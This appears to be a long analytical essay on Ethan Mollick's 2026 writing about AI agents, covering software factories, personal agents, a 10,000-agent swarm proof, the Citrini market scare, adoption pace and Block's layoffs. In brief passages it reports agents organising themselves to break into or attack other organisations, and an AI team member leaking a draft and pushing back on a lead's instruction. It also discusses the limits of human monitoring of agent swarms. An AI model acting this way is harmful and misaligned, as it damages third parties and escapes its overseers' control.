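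Some programmers doubt that they need a software factory. Separate Concerns' *We never needed software factories* (2026) points out that factories exist to make many identical things, whereas copying software costs almost nothing. It argues that agents have given programmers a better workshop, and that very few teams come close to making full use of ordinary agents. Osmani also finds that Claude Code or Codex can do a surprising amount with good specifications, and that a factory helps mainly when the same kind of work recurs. These objections count against Mollick's claim that experiments as radical as StrongDM's are "likely necessary". Most of the firms that followed StrongDM borrowed its loops and its insistence on proof, but not its ban on human review.

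### The Twilight Factory

Mollick (2026) later proposed a middle course in *Agency and Agents*, published on 31 August. It begins with a case in which OpenAI's agents organised themselves and broke into another company's systems, then describes the middle course, which he calls the Twilight Factory. Agents still do most of the work, but they call on people for approval, expertise, variety and interest.

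Some factories already relied on people for approval and expertise. Chauhan's preferred design lets routine changes through but holds risky ones for a person to approve, and his agents can stop and ask when they lack information. Variety could help with the blind spots that models share, since a person is likely to notice different things. Interest has little to do with catching errors, which suggests that Mollick wanted people involved for more than safety.

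Sverker Janson, who directs applied AI research at the Swedish institute RISE, doubts that a person can stay so far in the background. He says that every project of any size involves many choices, and that he has to guide the agent closely through them. In a Twilight Factory, the agent has to recognise which of those choices need a person. If it misses one, it will carry on without asking, and nobody will know there was a decision to make.

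Asking people too often also causes problems. In *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, Osmani argues that generating and testing code now cost almost nothing, while human judgment remains expensive and hard to scale. Answering 200 requests a day at two minutes each takes six hours and forty minutes. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), people in this position tend to trust the system even when it is wrong, lose focus because it is so rarely wrong, and eventually assume that approval is the agents' job.

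*The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, 30 November 2026) lists "dark and twilight factories" as one of four ways for an organisation to use AI. In both kinds of factory, AI takes on work that might otherwise belong to a person or a team, which changes the organisation deeply. The gentler alternative is to add AI to an existing team as a colleague. When Mollick and his own team tried this, they found that the AI took instructions from everyone and produced a great deal of material, and that nobody knew what its role was.

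## Personal agents and large groups of agents: what Mollick later corrected

When Mollick called early 2026 "an era of managing AIs", he meant "managing" quite literally. He wrote in his posts at the time that people would decide which work to give to agents and how to organise them. He expected organising them to resemble building a company, and to take a while to work out.

On 1 October 2026, Mollick (2026) wrote in *The Dot and the Swarm* that he had got "something fairly large wrong", because agents had learned to organise work among themselves. He still thought that people would hand whole tasks to AI, but he no longer thought that they would have to draw the organisation chart.

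Mollick had raised the question in July 2025, in a *One Useful Thing* post titled *The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can* and subtitled "Does process matter? We are about to find out." But he admits he had guessed that management, the subject he teaches and researches, would be an exception.

### The bitter lesson

The phrase "bitter lesson" comes from a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a computer scientist and pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that AI researchers keep trying to build their own understanding of a problem into their systems. This helps at first, but general methods that can use more computing power eventually do better. The lesson is bitter because years of expert work end up mattering little.

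Chess is the usual example. *The Bitter Lesson Ate Your AI Factory* (Zmiev, 2026) recounts that most researchers had spent years encoding human knowledge of the game, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 won with massive, deep search. Mollick gives two recent examples. Companies built elaborate systems to feed a model the right information at the right moment, and then models learned to look for it themselves. People also wrote long chains of prompts to lead a model through a job step by step, until newer models became better at planning the steps.

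Zmiev, a software developer, thinks software factories are going the same way, and he cites tests by other programmers. Dan Luu had agents write an implementation of Zstd, a data compression format, and tried 26 instructions about testing and a few popular ready-made sets. Agents with no extra instructions did well above average, while the popular sets did poorly. Kun Chen found that agents did worse when he asked them to write tests before code. On a benchmark called DeepSWE, a nearly bare harness did at least as well as Claude Code and Codex.

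These results support Mollick's correction only indirectly, since they concern instructions and harnesses, not groups of agents. "Well above average" also allows for a few instructions that helped. A smarter model may not need to be told how to work, but it can't guess what the customer wants, such as for a contractor's access to end at midnight. StrongDM's hidden scenarios mostly describe what the customer wants, so better models may not make them obsolete as quickly as Zmiev expects.

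Chess games also end in a clear result, so a program can always check whether a line of play ended well. Few managers get such a clear result from a decision. The bitter lesson may therefore apply to management unevenly, starting with work that a computer can check.

### Dots and Muse

Mollick's first piece of evidence was a new group of personal agents for the general public. He calls them "Clawlikes" because they draw on OpenClaw. Meta launched Muse in August 2026, and OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September. SpaceX, Google and a startup, Instinct, offer similar products.

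OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement, says that each Dot runs on the model GPT-6 Astra, has its own computer in the cloud, and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. The owner can reach it through ChatGPT, text messages, Slack, Teams or a voice call. It can work around the clock and learns its owner's preferences from feedback.

A personal agent watches its owner's accounts and decides for itself when something needs attention. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the agent notices that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. It checks whether the store matches lower prices, then asks for the owner's approval before starting a refund request.

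Mollick's own examples are similar. Muse found that he had an airline credit about to expire and, when he asked, contacted the airline to request an extension. Another agent found the wrong project number in an email he had sent to his town about a permit, and drafted a correction. He isn't sure how it detected the error. He writes that he used to look for these agents' mistakes, but they increasingly find his.

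Sabrina Ortiz, a technology reporter, had been sceptical of agents because she had rarely found a use for one. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026) says she switched on Dots on a whim and, without typing anything more, got notifications that "honestly amazed" her. She and Mollick are describing successes, but an agent that watches a whole inbox can also raise false alarms, and the owner has to read each alert to know whether it is real.

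Mollick thinks the tasks personal agents can do matter less than what their owners no longer have to explain. In his January example of a seven-hour task, asking, waiting and checking took about two hours. If the agent already knows the background and its owner does something else while it works, only the hour of checking remains. That raises the saving from about three hours to four and lowers the break-even chance of success from 29% to 14%. Most of the time the owner still spends then goes to checking, which a personal agent does little to reduce.

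Owners keep some control. Dots can sign in to websites through a password manager, and US subscribers can let them buy things through ChatGPT, but Ortiz says a purchase needs the owner's approval. A new screen shows what the agent is doing in the background, so the owner can stop or redirect it.

Muse was the most popular app in the App Store when Mollick wrote his correction. Three weeks later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, as Veiga (2026) reported in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*. That is about one person in forty, though some may not have come back after signing up. Dots reached fewer people at first because OpenAI limited them to its more expensive subscriptions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz that they needed a lot of computing power. On 2 December, OpenAI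 opened them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers and, after a delay for regulatory approval, to users in Europe.

### How 10,000 agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem

Personal agents made Mollick doubt that people had to brief an AI in detail. A mathematical proof that OpenAI announced on 8 September changed his mind about management.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wondered whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that they do. In their solution, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex that stretches like spaghetti, shrinking as it speeds up.

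OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account of how people and agents divided the work:

1. On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of problems that each carry a $1 million prize. They decided to try a new internal model on all the open ones, along with a few other important problems and some easier ones.
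2. They divided the agents into groups. Agents could send messages within their own group, run code, and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups had to show that the fluid's motion always stays smooth, and others that it can break down.
3. Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems in about 50 hours. It asked the same kind of question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the internal friction of a fluid.
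4. The researchers concluded that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution.
5. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. After some time, they used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and put these into new prompts.
6. On 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of roughly 10,000 found the proof. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and to verify it.

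The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes. Mollick asks how a human manager could have decided which messages mattered, or told 10,000 workers what to do on a problem that nobody knew how to solve. He describes OpenAI's own coordination as "remarkably thin", which is accurate for a workforce of that size, since nobody wrote a job description for each agent.

But the few decisions people made mattered a great deal. The Euler agents can't have finished before about hour 50, so the switch to Navier–Stokes came then or later, and the proof followed within 38 hours. A research director makes the same sort of decision when they see an early result and stop some projects to put more people on another. The group that succeeded was also among those that had received insights from other groups through Codex. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium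 Prize Problems* (2026) describes the agents as autonomous but working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, which is more accurate than Mollick's remark that OpenAI apparently used "AI alone".

If 10,000 agents sent all the messages, each sent about 270, or three an hour. Together they produced about 130 billion tokens of output, or about 48,000 per message, so most of the output was probably each agent's own reasoning and code, with occasional messages to the others.

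Even if each message were only 100 tokens long, an agent that read them all would have had to process 270 million tokens, about twenty times as much as the average agent wrote. Each agent almost certainly read only some of the messages. OpenAI doesn't explain whether the agents chose what to read or its engineers built a system that chose for them. If the engineers did, people rather than agents designed an important part of this organisation.

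The proof also doesn't show how much the messages helped. Suppose each of 10,000 agents had worked alone, with one chance in 10,000 of finding the answer. The chance that at least one succeeded would have been 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63%, so a large group can achieve a lot without any coordination. Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of METR's data suggests that copies of one model tend to fail at the same things, so in practice the chance would be lower. Measuring what the messages added would require comparing agents that could communicate with agents that couldn't, using the same model and the same budget.

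### Where the idea to try came from

Other mathematicians' work partly influenced the choice of problem. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on related problems for almost a year with the help of Claude and Codex. According to Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), they had a breakthrough on 15 August, and rumours of it reached OpenAI. Their result concerned the Euler equations with an outside force, while OpenAI's agents solved the version without one.

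OpenAI acknowledges that the pair solved their version first, and says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before it was published. It also says it's unlikely, but can't rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Willison suspects that knowing an unpublished solution exists may now be enough to prompt millions of dollars of AI work. Such a rumour is very useful to whoever assigns the agents, because it indicates which problems they have a real chance of solving.

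### When extra agents add little

A swarm is expensive to run. OpenAI executives put the cost of the solution in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculates that the 300 billion output tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At the same price, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

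More than half of the tokens therefore went to other problems, and Euler is the only one of these that OpenAI reports solving. Some of that effort was needed to find out which problem could be solved, since the researchers couldn't have known in advance. But people chose the problems, and a company with a smaller budget would have needed them to choose more carefully.

Adding agents also speeds up a job only as far as its parts can run at the same time. If a share *s* of the work has to happen in sequence, *N* agents can finish it at most 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*) times as fast as one. When *s* is 10%, the limit is about 5.3 times for ten agents and just under ten times for 10,000. The formula leaves out the time agents spend reading one another's messages, which can make a large group slower than a small one. A large group is much better suited to searching for a proof, where thousands of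 agents can try different ideas at once, than to writing a report in which each section depends on the one before.

Another advantage of searching for a proof is that Lean can reject a wrong one. If a program throws out the bad ideas, thousands of agents can produce them without making much work for anyone. When a person has to judge the results, every extra agent adds to that person's work.

Mollick's own experiment with Codex shows how easily the number of agents grows. It used three agents when he asked it to brainstorm ideas for his next post and choose one. He then outlined three teams in a few sentences (brainstormers, researchers and a panel of readers), and it used thirteen. He presents this as a sign of how little organising he had to do, but he doesn't say whether the extra agents improved the ideas.

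Mollick's correction is right that agents can divide up a large, checkable problem without a detailed plan from people, which he had expected to be hard. It is less clear that they can do the same when the goal is vague or people disagree about it, as is the case in much of what managers do.

### The conjurer

By the time *Co-Existence* came out on 20 October, Mollick had a new name for the person in charge. In *Co-Intelligence*, he had written about centaurs and cyborgs. Centaurs divide the work between themselves and AI, like a consultant who writes the analysis and leaves the charts to AI. Cyborgs blend their work with the AI's throughout, like a consultant who passes each paragraph back and forth with a chatbot. Both stay involved at every stage, but, as Mollick put it on publication day, "you can only be in so many loops at once".

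The new book adds the conjurer, who summons agents when needed, assigns them work and evaluates what comes back. Mollick made the charts for that day's post this way. He gave Claude Opus 5.5 a couple of sentences with suggestions, and a single coordinating agent created others as needed, instructed them and reported to him. He had it make many versions, picked some, and answered others with "make it better". It also caught an arithmetic mistake, as he had been about to give the time between his two books as 28 months instead of 30.

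A conjurer still does part of a manager's job, starting with choosing goals. OpenAI's researchers picked the problems and decided when to drop most of them, and Mollick decided he wanted charts.

Judging the results is harder, and increasingly so as the conjurer does less of the work. In *Co-Existence*, Mollick (2026) lists knowing when to say "I don't know" among the things that AI still does badly. An agent may therefore present a guess as confidently as a fact, and someone who hasn't watched it work has few clues to tell them apart. "Make it better" works for a chart because a person can see at a glance whether it has improved. To judge a tax return or a legal brief, the conjurer needs to know the subject or find somebody who does.

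People also have to set limits. Mollick calls conjuring the most powerful way to use AI, but warns that people lose control over exactly how the AI gets its results. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, agents formed teams that nobody had planned and used them to attack another organisation. OpenAI kept its mathematical swarm isolated and monitored it throughout, but no person could have followed the whole conversation, because reading 2.7 million messages at one every ten seconds, day and night, would take more than ten months. When a group finishes in four days, people have to set the limits before it starts and leave much of the monitoring to software.

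## Citrini Research's fictional crisis and the pace of company adoption

Mollick's first example of disruption is a stock market fall on Monday, 23 February 2026. The day before, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, had published a fictional memo from June 2028 about an economy wrecked by AI. eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI* says that James van Geelen, the firm's chief executive, and Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur and investor in Florida, wrote the memo.

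Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026) is better known by its online title, "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". Van Geelen and Shah call it "a scenario, not a prediction". Linas writes in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis* that the piece reached 16 million people on X.

### From coding agents to bad mortgages

The story runs as follows:

1. In late 2025, coding agents become good enough for a company to build a rough copy of the business software it rents. In 2026, many companies only threaten to do so, but the threat gets them discounts. One buyer renews a contract at 30% off.
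2. Software makers lose revenue, so they cut staff and spend the savings on AI. Some charge per user, so a client that dismisses 15% of its employees also cancels 15% of its licences.
3. By early 2027, ordinary people have agents that shop for them in the background. The agents compare every price and have no habits, so travel sites, insurers, estate agents and delivery apps lose the money they made from customers' inertia. Agents also start paying in ways that avoid card fees.
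4. Office workers who lose their jobs take worse-paid ones, and those who keep theirs save more in case they are next. The best-paid tenth of Americans do more than half of consumer spending, so the economy is in recession by the second quarter of 2027.
5. From the third quarter of 2027, software companies default on private credit, meaning loans from investment firms instead of banks. Life insurers own many of these loans, so the losses reach household savings.
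6. By June 2028, unemployment is 10.2%, share prices are 38% below their peak of October 2026, and lenders have begun to doubt the mortgages of people with excellent credit records.

Several of these links are ordinary mechanisms that would work at any speed. A buyer with an alternative can negotiate a better price, and a lender who counted on subscriptions renewing is in trouble if they don't. Other links are assumptions that agents will become cheap and reliable enough to replace huge numbers of people within about two years, that few new jobs will appear that people do better than agents, and that governments will respond too late.

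The story also depends on what happens to the money that companies save. Van Geelen and Shah give the example of a company that cuts its annual spending on employees from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Its workers lose $30 million. AI suppliers gain $15 million, and the company keeps the other $15 million as profit or passes it on through lower prices. If the workers would have spent a share *w* of the $30 million, and the people who now have it spend or invest a share *r*, demand falls by 30(*w* − *r*) million dollars. With *w* at 0.9 and *r* at 0.6, it falls by $9 million. If *r* is also 0.9, demand doesn't fall, although the workers are just as badly off.

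The crisis therefore requires *r* to stay low for years, which the memo asserts with little argument. Bloch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom* starts from the same premise of very capable AI but ends with prosperity.

### What fell, and when

On 23 February, the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 1% and the Nasdaq fell 1.1%. Some shares fell much further. Most of the figures below come from Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026). DoorDash's comes from a CNN report quoted in Observational Epidemiology's *Traders who have ignored threats to Fed independence* (2026), and Mastercard's comes from Wealth Professional's *Stocks discover there is no “Liberation Day” from tariffs or AI risk*.

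| Company | Fall on 23 February | Named in the memo? | Other news affecting the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Express | 7.2% | Yes | None specific |
| Capital One | 8.8% | Yes | None specific |
| Mastercard | Nearly 6% | Yes | None specific |
| DoorDash | 6.6% | Yes | None specific |
| KKR (private equity) | 8.9% | Yes | Blue Owl's limits on withdrawals |
| Blue Owl (private credit) | 3.4% | Yes | Its own limits on withdrawals |
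| IBM | 13.1% | No | Claude's ability to update old COBOL programs |
| CrowdStrike (security) | 9.8% | No | A new Anthropic tool that finds security flaws |
| Datadog (software) | 11.3% | No | General fear of AI competition |

The largest falls in the table were at companies the memo doesn't mention. IBM had its worst day since 2000, which traders blamed on Anthropic's announcement about COBOL, a decades-old programming language that many banks still use. President Trump had also raised a new tariff on imports from 10% to 15% the Saturday before. The Associated Press report on the day, *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026), doesn't mention Citrini.

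The evidence for the memo's influence is strongest for the payment companies. *Stock Market Update* doesn't name Citrini either, but it attributes these companies' losses to fear that AI would reduce spending by people with high incomes. Investors worried about software had no obvious reason to sell American Express that Monday unless they had come across this argument. Wealth Professional also reports that CNBC heard the memo cited on trading floors. However, the memo names both Blue Owl and KKR, yet Blue Owl fell much less, and Ares, a similar firm that the memo doesn't name, fell 7%.

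The timing doesn't settle whether the tariff or the memo triggered the selling. Sosnick (2026), a strategist at Interactive Brokers, noted at midday that the S&P 500 had opened roughly flat and briefly risen before the selling began in software and spread to financial companies. Traders already knew about the 15% tariff by then, which makes it a less likely trigger, but the memo had also been public since Sunday.

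Investors had also been selling off these kinds of shares for weeks. On 12 February the S&P 500 fell 1.6%, more than it did after the memo, as Choe (2026) reported in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*. Five days later, Flight (2026) wrote in *Infl-AI-tion Risks* that fear of AI displacing businesses was dominating markets. Van Geelen and Shah gave nervous investors a story that connected software to credit cards, food delivery and private loans, which probably explains why the selling spread on Monday. The story doesn't explain most of the year's losses in software, and it may explain only a small part of that day's fall in the index. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests, with suitable care, that the dip may have been the first "partly caused" by self-published fiction.

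On Tuesday the S&P 500 rose 0.8% and recovered nearly three quarters of Monday's drop, according to CBA Newsroom's *US stocks rise after getting a reminder of AI's potential upsides* (2026). The chipmaker AMD led the gains, rising 8.8% after it announced a large sale to Meta. An announcement from Anthropic had pushed software shares down on Monday. On Tuesday the company announced new tools that it was developing with software and data companies, and Reuters (2026) reported that the partners' shares rose. IBM rose only 2.7% and remained almost 11% below its price on the previous Friday.

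### What economists and analysts replied

Pierre Yared, acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, called the memo "science fiction", according to Deep News' *White House Economist Dismisses AI Doomsday Report*. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman compared the reaction to the panic over the 1938 radio play *The War of the Worlds*. He thought the memo might have contributed to Monday's fall in the stock market but pointed out that it contained no news. The economist Marco Annunziata thinks investors' real fear is that AI will pay off too slowly to justify what companies are spending on it, according to a summary of replies by the CHRO Association, which represents heads of human resources.

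The trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) published the most detailed rebuttal, on 24 February. It makes three main arguments.

The first objection is that everything an economy produces is counted as consumption, investment, government spending or net exports, so measured output can't keep rising while total demand collapses. This is a good objection to what van Geelen and Shah call "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates. It is less damaging to the rest of their story, in which real output starts to shrink in early 2027, because a recession doesn't break any accounting rule. Citadel Securities accepts that demand could fall if wages dropped and nothing else rose to compensate, which is the case of a low *r* in the example above, but thinks profits, public spending or new investment would fill most of the gap.

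It also argues that computing power limits how many people AI can replace. If companies tried to automate office work everywhere at once, they would bid up the price of computing until people were cheaper for some tasks. Van Geelen and Shah suppose that an agent can do the work of a $180,000 product manager for $200 a month. StrongDM's rule of thumb of $1,000 a day per engineer is about a hundred times the agent's price, and more than the product manager's salary. Flight (2026) adds in a follow-up, *The Economics of Intelligence*, that the computing a task needs grows with the square of its complexity. An agent's total input grows in a similar way when it rereads its whole history at every step, though engineers have found ways to reduce that cost. Prices for a fixed piece of work have also been falling fast, so the limit may be temporary.

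The third argument, about speed, matters most for Mollick's essay. New technologies usually spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining users have less to gain. AI may improve itself, but companies still have to buy it, connect it to their systems and reorganise around it. Citadel Securities argues that people were confusing self-improvement with adoption. It cites survey data from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis in which daily use of AI at work looked "unexpectedly stable". The data can have covered only the first weeks of the agents that impressed programmers that winter. They are good evidence that job displacement wasn't imminent in February, but weaker evidence about what will happen by 2028.

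Linas makes a similar point, estimating that the memo's scenario requires the economy to change 10 to 12 times faster than in any historical precedent, while every force that would normally slow the damage fails at once.

Van Geelen and Shah had answered some of this in advance. They wrote that they were certain some of their scenarios wouldn't happen, and that the feedback loops hadn't begun. They answered the argument from history by saying that every new job created by earlier technologies needed a person to do it, whereas AI is improving at the tasks that displaced workers would move to. Shah repeated on the podcast Hidden Forces that AI is a categorically different technology, and he has proposed a set of policies, the American Prosperity Compact, for managing the loss of jobs. If he is right, the new jobs may never come, but his claim is about where the economy ends up, and it gives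 little reason to think the change will take two years instead of twenty.

### How the story compares with 2026

The opening steps partly came true. Coding agents improved sharply in late 2025, although this had already happened when van Geelen and Shah wrote. Software shares crashed in early 2026, and by 24 February the S&P's software index was down 23% for the year, according to KELO (2026). Some firms have begun replacing bought software with their own. Twill, for example, used agents to help it leave its no-code platform, though it is a tiny company.

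Muse and Dots brought background shopping agents to market slightly earlier than Citrini's fictional memo had them arriving. The Dot that notices a cheaper television is much like the agents in the memo. But Dots ask their owners to approve purchases, while the memo's agents contest every fee without asking anyone. Agents that act without approval are a greater threat to companies that rely on customers not paying attention.

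In the memo, job openings are collapsing by October 2026 and interest rates on government bonds then fall. The economy moved in the opposite direction, at least until the summer. Around June, Citrini Research itself reported that US employers had added 172,000 jobs in May, nearly twice what forecasters expected, after several strong months. By mid-2026, traders had stopped betting on cuts to official interest rates and started betting on rises, according to Citadel Securities' *Don't Get Behind the Curve*, which calls the fears about the labour market "unfounded". Strong hiring in May doesn't rule out a later fall, and employment figures for the whole economy can hide losses in particular jobs.

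Private credit was in trouble before anyone blamed agents. Two of the companies whose failures alarmed investors in 2025 were Tricolor, which sold and financed used cars, and First Brands, which made car parts. The memo's wave of software defaults isn't due until the second half of 2027.

Mollick's forecast that revelations about AI would shock markets was safe, because such shocks were already common. Bloomberg describes waves of AI-related selling over the previous year or so, some prompted by worries about cheaper Chinese competition and others by worries about a possible bubble. AI continued to move share prices after his essay, but not always for the reason he gave. Flight attributed April's price moves to investors realising that they had underestimated how much computing AI would need, which is good for companies that sell chips. By June, according to Citrini, investors were paying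 closer attention to interest rates.

### How much have companies changed?

Citrini and Citadel Securities disagree mainly about how quickly companies adopt AI. In March, Mollick took a position between them. He wrote that companies were "still very early", so little had changed in most of them, but he expected sudden shifts as some worked out how to use agents.

Survey estimates of how many companies use AI vary widely, partly because the questions differ. Until late 2025, the US Census Bureau asked businesses whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and about 10% said yes. When it began asking about AI use in any business function, such as marketing or accounting, the figure rose to about 17%. The new wording probably explains most of that increase.

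Adoption rates also depend on whether a survey counts firms or workers. For example, an economy might have 90 shops with five employees each and ten companies with 500 each. If all ten companies and nine of the shops use AI, then 19% of firms use it, but those firms employ 93% of workers. Neither figure measures how many people use AI or how often.

The share of working hours is usually the most informative figure, and the smallest. In a national survey from August 2024, about 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. If AI makes the assisted work 25% more productive, the gain for the whole economy is between 0.125% and 0.875%. That survey predates agents, and use has surely grown. If AI assisted with 20% of working hours, the same calculation would give a gain of 5%.

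Executives' own judgments are less reliable, and at least some of the enthusiasm in surveys of managers is probably wishful thinking. Messer (2026), in *Collective[i] cofounder*, reports that 76% of executives think their companies are leaders in AI, while only 10% are. Messer's company sells AI to businesses, so he has a reason to tell executives that they are behind. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The secret truth is corporate America is moving too slow on AI*, also says adoption is far too slow.

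Estimates of the effect on productivity vary even more. According to Wachter and Wachter, the economist Daron Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.7 percentage points to total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) over ten years. At the other extreme, they cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who expects AI to produce decades of scientific progress within years. The gain of about a quarter in merged code among Microsoft's engineers is much larger than Acemoglu's estimate for the whole economy, but programmers are a small part of the workforce. Todd had found no large effect on GDP by October.

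Mollick's account from November helps explain how a few teams can make huge gains while their company's total output rises only a little. He writes that inside almost every company that has adopted AI aggressively, a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive than a year earlier. Suppose a company of 10,000 people has four such teams of three, and that everyone's work was equally valuable before. If those twelve people become ten times as productive, the company's output rises by about 1%, and if they become a hundred times as productive, it rises by about 12%. These multiples come from conversations with executives, so they may well be too high. The company would also benefit less if the fast teams had to wait for slower ones.

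He says the teams have caused political fights and organisational strain instead of a company-wide boom. He thinks this is partly because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build AI for individual users. A company that gives 10,000 people an agent each has "10,000 private AI accounts", and nobody has worked out how these should work together.

He also describes a study in which researchers at Google put an AI colleague on more than 20 real teams for five months. It did a lot of useful work but handled social situations badly. When somebody casually asked how a poster was coming along, it posted a link to a draft its owner hadn't wanted anyone to see. It also bothered senior people with minor problems. After an engineering lead told it in front of the team to stop talking, it messaged the lead privately, asking to take that sort of feedback offline.

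So the remark from March about most organisations still seems right if it refers to how they are run. Many have changed the tools that people use, but far fewer have changed who decides what, how teams share work or what they expect a department to produce.

### Why electricity took forty years

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for slow change in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They separate inventing a method, turning it into products, getting people to use the products, and reorganising work around them. They argue that the early stages can move very fast without speeding up the later ones, because people, organisations and laws change at their own pace.

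Electricity is their main example. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, electric power did little for measured productivity. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the power to the machines. Many owners first replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept everything else, so they gained little.

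The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of production instead of along a shaft. That required new buildings, new skills and new ways of supervising people, and each industry had to learn by trial what worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to need the same kind of experimentation. They also expect adoption to take longer where mistakes are dangerous, because companies and regulators will want evidence before they trust AI.

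A company that gives everyone a chatbot but keeps its meetings, approvals and job descriptions the same is doing roughly what the early factory owners did. StrongDM's software factory is closer to the redesigned plant, but few of StrongDM's imitators copied its approach in full.

There are good reasons to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did. Companies already have the computers and internet connections it needs, and agents can use software designed for people. Agents can also help with the redesign. Competition could speed up adoption too. Van Geelen and Shah point out that Kodak and Blockbuster could resist new technology for a while, but software companies threatened by AI must adopt it at once to survive. Consumers also don't need their employer's permission to sign up for an agent such as Muse.

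Better software doesn't remove all the delays, though. An agent can draft a new organisation chart in a minute, but it can't make two departments agree to it, and a company may want to see a new system handle a full year of accounts before trusting it with the next. Writing things down should get much faster, but decisions that involve trust and power probably won't speed up nearly as much. A decade or so for deep changes in large companies seems more plausible than either two years or forty.

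### The overhang

In *The Overhang* (September 2026), Mollick defines the "capability overhang" as the gap between what AI models can do and what almost anyone is doing with them. He thinks GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 could already transform large parts of the economy, even if nobody built anything better.

Mollick's examples are things he made for fun. He had GPT-6 Astra turn *Zork*, a text adventure from 1977, into a three-dimensional game. Fable 5.1 rebuilt the library of the novelist Umberto Eco from videos, photographs and catalogues. It worked out how the rooms were arranged without a floor plan, placed about 5,000 identifiable books among 27,000 shelf slots, and marked each one as certain, a guess or unknown. Mollick estimates each project would have taken people weeks. He also asked for a trailer for his book, and in 45 minutes the model made an animated film using 3D software he hadn't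 known it could operate.

These projects show that one curious person can find abilities that most users never look for. They are less convincing as evidence about the economy, because an error such as a book on the wrong shelf doesn't lose anyone money, and Mollick didn't need a colleague's approval for any of them. A bank using the same model has to worry about losing money through errors and about getting internal approval.

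The overhang is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Factory owners in 1900 had one too, since electric motors could already do far more than their buildings allowed. But a large overhang also means that a company that solves the organisational problem can improve quickly, without waiting for a better model. Progress may then look uneven, with little change in most firms for years and abrupt change in a few, which is close to what Mollick predicted in March.

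Mollick hasn't settled on one reason for the gap. In September he mostly blamed the way individuals use AI, and advised them to bring their own expertise, breadth of knowledge, taste and initiative to it. In November he put more blame on tools that serve one person at a time. The second explanation is more critical of the companies that sell AI. It also better fits the small, frustrated teams he describes, because their members already know how to use AI well.

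## Block's layoffs and the evidence on AI and jobs

Mollick's second example is the layoffs at Block, which came three days after the Citrini sell-off. Block is a financial technology company that owns Square, which processes card payments for shops and restaurants, and Cash App, which people use to send money, bank and borrow. On 26 February 2026 its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, who co-founded Twitter, announced that the company would cut its staff from more than 10,000 people to just under 6,000.

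In Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*, Dorsey gave AI as the reason for the layoffs. "Intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company," he wrote, adding that a much smaller team could use them to do more and better work. He expected most companies to make similar changes within a year. Block was growing when it made the cuts. Its gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct cost of its services, was 24% higher in the last quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, and it raised its forecast for 2026 on the day of the layoffs.

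Block's severance package included 20 weeks' pay plus a week for each year of service, six months of health cover and $5,000, according to *Block’s CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months* (Estrada, 2026). Block's shares rose almost 17% the day after it announced the layoffs, Fortune (2026) reported.

Block told its regulator in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) that the cuts were meant to "better align our organizational structure with our operating model and strategic priorities". The filing mentions AI only in its list of risks, as a benefit that might not arrive. Lawyers write such filings cautiously, so the absence of AI from the stated reason is only weak evidence against Dorsey's account.

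### Could AI do the work of 4,000 people?

Block did use AI tools daily. Its finance and operations chief, Amrita Ahuja, told Estrada that employees had been using goose, an agent built in-house, for about 18 months. She said that productivity per engineer had risen 40% since September, and that a model for judging lending risk, which used to take a full quarter to build, had taken a fraction of the time.

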